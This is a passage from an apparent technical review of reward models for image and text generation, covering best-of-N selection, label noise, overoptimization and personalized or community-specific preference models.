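where m(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. For eight outputs, m is 1.42. By the arcsine formula, a reward model with r = 0.5 puts 67% of pairs in the right order. Choosing from eight outputs with this model gains 0.71 standard deviations, half of what a perfect judge would gain. An accuracy that looks poor on a benchmark can therefore be quite useful.

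Hu and colleagues at Meta used best-of-N selection to test whether a judge's score on their own benchmark, Multimodal RewardBench 2, predicts how useful the judge is in practice. Seven vision-language models served as judges. For each of four tasks, two generators made eight outputs per prompt, and each judge picked a winner by knockout tournament. For every task and generator, the judges' benchmark scores correlated at more than 0.8 with how well the outputs they picked performed. With GPT-5 as the judge, the image generator FLUX improved from 73% to 79% on GenAI-Bench, and GPT-4o improved from 32% to 45% on EMMA, a set of reasoning problems.

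With seven judges, a single correlation of 0.8 has a confidence interval of about 0.12 to 0.97. Eight correlations above 0.8 are more convincing, but they all involve the same judges, and a generally more capable model would do well on both measures. Hu and colleagues scored the chosen outputs with each task's own metric instead of asking people which they preferred. This matters little for EMMA, where answers are right or wrong. For images, the judge and the metric could both give high scores to features that people don't like.

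Two studies asked people to judge the results. In one, Ma and colleagues used reward models to pick a generator for each prompt and then refine its image over several rounds. On 100 prompts, people preferred the images chosen with HPSv3 to those chosen with ImageReward 87% of the time. But every competing image was also chosen with a reward model, so the test doesn't show whether people would prefer the chosen images to ones produced without this selection.

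*Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* compared unoptimized images with images whose prompts had been optimized using a reward model. In each of up to five rounds, a language model wrote 20 variants of the prompt, and the reward model chose which one to build on. Participants then made 7,650 comparisons between the results for 18 prompts. The unoptimized images had an Elo score of 1016, compared with 959 for those optimized with HPSv3 and 922 for those optimized with Q-Align, both general reward models. At these scores, people would choose the unoptimized image over the HPSv3 version about 58% of the time.

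Random errors in a reward model would make selection less effective, but they wouldn't push quality below where it started. Rewriting alone could lower quality, but images that went through the same process with the study's own reward model scored higher than the untouched ones. HPSv3 and Q-Align must therefore have systematic errors that strong selection brings out. The researchers describe the resulting images as oversaturated and generic. The test used only eighteen prompts, but the result is a serious warning because HPSv3 ranks whole generators well and still seems to be a poor target to optimize.

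### Reward models trained on wrong labels

The participants in Wu's choice blindness experiment rarely noticed when someone swapped their answer. Wu also tested how swapped labels affect reward models, using 160,800 pairs of text responses from a public dataset. He reversed a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training labels, left the test labels unchanged, and trained models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters.

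Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. With 30% reversed, the smaller model was still right on more than 61% of pairs. The Bradley-Terry formula helps explain this. If 75% of people prefer the first response and a random 30% of labels are reversed, 60% of labels still favor it (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3). The best-fitting gap between the scores falls from ln(75/25) = 1.10 to ln(60/40) = 0.41, but the first response still has the higher score. Pairwise accuracy depends only on which score is higher, so it barely reflects the smaller gap. The average gap halved when about 16% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one.

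Accuracy also hides changes that cancel out. With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model changed its choice on 11.3% of test pairs. Its accuracy fell by 0.9 points, so about 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right.

Wu then had the models choose the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored the chosen responses with a model trained on the original labels. The benefit of selection shrank as the share of reversed labels grew, and disappeared at 50%. But the corrupted models' own scores for the chosen responses kept rising with the number of candidates. This would happen even if the scores were random, because the highest of 64 random numbers is on average larger than the highest of eight. A developer who looks only at the reward model's own scores would therefore see steady improvement even when the responses are not getting better.

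The result at 50% is an extreme case, because labels reversed half the time contain no information about preference. Wu also used another reward model as the judge instead of people, and that model had learned from labels that were already noisy. The participants in his human experiment agreed with only 56.1% of the dataset's labels.

A more worrying result for ordinary datasets is that random label errors made the models rely more on length, a superficial cue. The correlation between a response's length and its score was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.29 with 30% of the labels reversed. More prompts can't remove this kind of bias.

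Wu also reversed the closest 30% of pairs, which did far more harm than reversing the clearest 30%. He argues that people are most easily misled on close pairs. But people who can't decide would get about half of those pairs wrong, so reversing all of them probably exaggerates the problem.

More labels can make up for some of the noise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human annotators and trained much smaller ones on its choices. They proved that the gain from selection can't exceed

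σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt, and K measures how strongly the method selects. For best-of-N, K is ln N − (N − 1)/N. Once K exceeds the other term, only more comparisons can raise this limit.

In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, the best gain grew roughly in proportion to √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the range they tested, raises the gain by only about 40%. The pattern held when noise reversed 33.6% of the labels, although the fit was a little looser. Two labels that are each right 66.4% of the time agree on at most 66.4% of pairs on average, so this noise is at least roughly as heavy as the disagreement in ImageReward. Aouad and colleagues suspect that noisy labels need more comparisons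 before the errors average out. The noise was random by design, so the experiments don't test the effect of biases that annotators share.

### Models of one person

Averaging many people's judgments recovers the taste they share but loses their individual differences. If generator A wins 55% of votes against generator B, everyone may prefer A on 55% of prompts, or 55% of people may prefer A every time. Both cases produce the same leaderboard, but in the second, 45% of users would be better off with B. A model of each person's taste could serve those users, and would have a higher noise ceiling than a model of the average.

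*Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* also tested a reward model that learns each user's taste. About 200 people gave nearly 70,000 ratings to 5,077 images, or about 15 per image. The reward model receives the image, the prompt, facts such as the user's age and gender, and a set of numbers learned for that user. For a new user, it uses 15 rated images to find the five most similar people in its training data, then blends their numbers.

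For 27 new users, this model ordered 66.3% of pairs correctly, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3. Part of this two-point difference may come from training on the same kind of images and ratings. A better test used pairs that two users ranked in opposite orders. A model that gives each image the same score for every user is right about one of them and wrong about the other, so it gets exactly 50%. The personal model scored 61.4% for users in its training data and 55.2% for new ones. These figures are low, but a model based only on shared taste couldn't have reached them.

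The study of optimized images supports the same conclusion. Images optimized for the viewer scored 1065, images optimized for someone else scored 1038, and untouched images scored 1016. Viewers would therefore prefer their own version to someone else's only about 54% of the time, and nearly half of the improvement over the untouched images did not depend on the viewer's own taste.

Lee, Heo and Lee (2025) report much larger gains in *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation*. Their vision-language model writes possible reasons for each of a user's past choices, turns the reasons into criteria and scores two new images against them. They built a test from 75 user records in which people had ranked sets of four images.

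| Test | Personal model | Best general model |
|---|---|---|
| *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, new users | 66.3% | 64.3% |
| Same study, opposite preferences, known users | 61.4% | 50% by design |
| Same study, opposite preferences, new users | 55.2% | 50% by design |
| Lee and colleagues, own test | 84.9% | 67.9% |
| Lee and colleagues, Pick-a-Pic | 63.8% | 59.9% |

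The gain of 17 points is uncertain, because the test seems to have had only 53 pairs or a small multiple of that. Nearly all the published scores on it are multiples of 1/53, or halfway between two of them. With 53 pairs, 17 points is nine pairs, and the true gain could be anywhere from a few points to 30. Private taste also matters more in this test than in ordinary use, because Lee and colleagues removed sets of images that seemed unlikely to divide people.

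Their Pick-a-Pic results are also odd. PickScore, which scored 70.5% on the dataset's official test, got only 51.0% in their version. HPSv2 scored 6.65% when they left out ties, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The way they scored ties or chose pairs must have put these older models at a disadvantage. Their own model's accuracy rose steadily as it was given more of a user's past choices, from one to eight, which is better evidence for personalization.

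A few choices are thin evidence about anyone. Someone who doesn't care about brightness would still pick the brighter image in at least 11 of 15 pairs about 6% of the time, so a model that checks many such features will find false preferences. Researchers have tried several ways around this:

- **Learning only a few numbers per person.** *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) adds up the scores of existing reward models, with different weights for each user. The weighted sum predicted preferences better than the best single score. In the first experiments, though, the researchers created artificial users from weighted sums of the same scores, which guaranteed that the method could fit them. They then moved on to real users from Pick-a-Pic.
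- **Borrowing from similar people.** Yang (2026), in *Personalized Image Aesthetic Assessment via Preference-rich Sample Mining and Cohort Merging*, does this, and concentrates on images that divide people or that the user rated unusually. An image that everyone likes reveals little about one person. The method beat earlier ones on four databases.
- **Asking people directly.** The system in *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (2026) interviews people about their taste and then predicts their ratings better than human predictors do. The researchers suggest that any remaining gap may reflect the uniqueness of each person's experience. Some of it must also be ordinary error, since people don't repeat their own ratings exactly.

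In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) give the reward model a criterion in words instead of modeling the person, and annotators choose the better output by that criterion. Their benchmark has 3,725 pairs across nine tasks, covering images, video and sound among other formats, and their model scored 73.7% when ties were left out. Two people who disagree about whether realism matters may still agree on which image is more realistic, so stating the criterion turns some questions of taste into questions people can agree on. It can't help with tastes people can't put into words. Jin and colleagues also dropped 15% of cases because annotators still disagreed.

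### Models of a community

Some groups have standards of their own. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* describes models for three organizations: one for Kenyans with vision impairments, one for Kenyans of short stature and one for little people in the United States. The researchers generated 300 images for each organization and asked a representative to rate them, although one of the three didn't rate the full set. They trained a separate model on each representative's ratings and tested it on 90 to 120 new images. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation with the representative's ratings. LLaVAScore was the best general metric.

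| Community | Community model | LLaVAScore | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, vision impairments | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Kenya, short stature | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| United States, little people | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.17 |

None of the community models' three leads over LLaVAScore is significant after correction for multiple tests, but combining their p-values of 0.19, 0.08 and 0.03 by Fisher's method gives about 0.02. The community models are probably better, though by an uncertain margin.

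The models trained on each community's ratings were also useful as filters. Without that training, the same vision-language model let through 95–100% of the images that the representatives had rated as bad. With it, the model let through 20–50% of them and kept 69–90% of the good ones. Only one person rated images for each organization, so the models may have learned some of that person's private taste along with the community's standard. Ratings from a second member of each organization would show how much of what they learned was private taste.

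### Personal taste or a shared standard

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues for modeling each person's preferences about text. If 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful qualifications, a model trained on their combined choices gives everyone direct answers. Someone in the minority on several such questions gets a model that suits them badly on all of them. Adding annotators wouldn't help, because it would only make the estimate of the majority's preference more precise.

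The main objection to giving every user a different reward model is that, without shared standards, nobody can easily audit all the models or say which generator is better. A model of someone's tastes can also be used to manipulate them, or can keep showing them what they already like. In response, Gârbacea proposes letting style, tone and level of detail vary by user while keeping factual accuracy and safety the same for everyone. She adds that training on averages also has a drawback, because it makes what people read more uniform.

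For images, a similar division would leave color, mood and composition to each user's taste and apply one standard to errors such as extra fingers or a missing object. Whose taste to model also depends on what the image is for. Someone decorating a bedroom needs a model of their own taste, but a railway company choosing a poster needs to know the taste that thousands of passengers share.

Gârbacea also considers the objection that preferences are too unstable to learn from, and replies that instability calls for more sophisticated models. Such a model can handle preferences that change with the situation by taking the situation into account, but it can't predict random error. If someone would choose differently tomorrow for no reason a model could observe, the model can't predict that choice however much data it has about the person, and the only remedy is to ask them again.

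Most benchmarks can't measure how much personal models would improve predictions. When a majority vote decides the label, a model that correctly predicts a dissenter's choice is marked wrong. Scoring a personal model requires several choices by the same person and a record of who made each one. Pick-a-Pic includes user identifiers, but according to *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, ImageReward and HPDv2 have no labels for individual users.
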